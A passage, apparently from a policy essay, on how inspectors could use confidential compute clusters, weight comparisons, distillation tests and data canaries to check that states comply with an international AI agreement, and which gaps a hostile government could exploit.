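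Baker and colleagues still list building such clusters as an open problem. The closest thing to a demonstration is a pilot in which the UK AI Security Institute ran confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, using security features in the chips. The pilot shows that a cooperative company can allow tests without revealing its secrets, but it does not show that the arrangement would withstand a hostile government.

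| What the state has to show | Most useful evidence in the cluster | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The model came from the declared run | The transcript, with some intervals rerun | New kinds of forgery; reinforcement learning |
| It stayed under a compute limit | The transcript, plus an account of what all the chips did | Hidden chips; sensors that nobody has built |
| It did not learn from prohibited data | A search of the declared data; canaries for texts that contain them | Small undeclared additions |
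| It was not built from another state's weights | A comparison of weights | The state may submit a different model |
| It was not built from another state's outputs | Tests of the training data and of successive checkpoints | Paraphrased text; innocent ways of obtaining the outputs |

Comparing weights is the test best suited to an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check independently, and argues that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful behavior in advance. A weight comparison comes fairly close to such a measurement for the narrower question of whether two models share weights, because two laboratories with the same files and software should get the same result. The state that claims its model was stolen would also have to bring its own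 weights into the cluster, so it needs the same protection as the accused.

A negative result deserves less trust than a positive one. Zhu and colleagues' robust test withstood the changes they tried, but a government with years to prepare could try others. It could also give inspectors the weights of a different model that complies with the agreement. To detect this substitution, inspectors would have to match the weights they receive to hashes from the chips that run the suspected model, which requires the recording system that Shavit proposed.

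Distillation tests are weak when inspectors have only the finished model, since a few hundred answers from another teacher can hide the original teacher's style. A verified transcript would include the checkpoints from before and after each stage of training, which Rawat and colleagues' test needs as reference models and outsiders seldom have. Inspectors could also compare the checkpoints in sequence and look for the teacher's influence in those saved before later training hid it.

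The transcript would also contain the training texts, and recognizing a text's author is easier than recognizing the teacher of a model trained on that text. A state could still paraphrase the answers before training on them.

Baker and colleagues suggest requiring a state to show where a random sample of its data came from, for example by locating it in a public dataset or running the program that generated it. This could help distinguish a collection campaign from contamination, which tests of the model alone can't do. But the state could have someone else publish the answers first, then truthfully cite the public dataset as its source.

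Once inspectors have the declared data, they can search it directly, so ordinary dataset tests are useful mainly for checking whether the state left something out. Membership inference is too weak to find a single missing document, but canaries would work better. A government worried about copying could plant them in its own texts and register them with the inspectors in advance. The inspectors could then test for them inside the cluster, where the state can't refuse to provide token probabilities.
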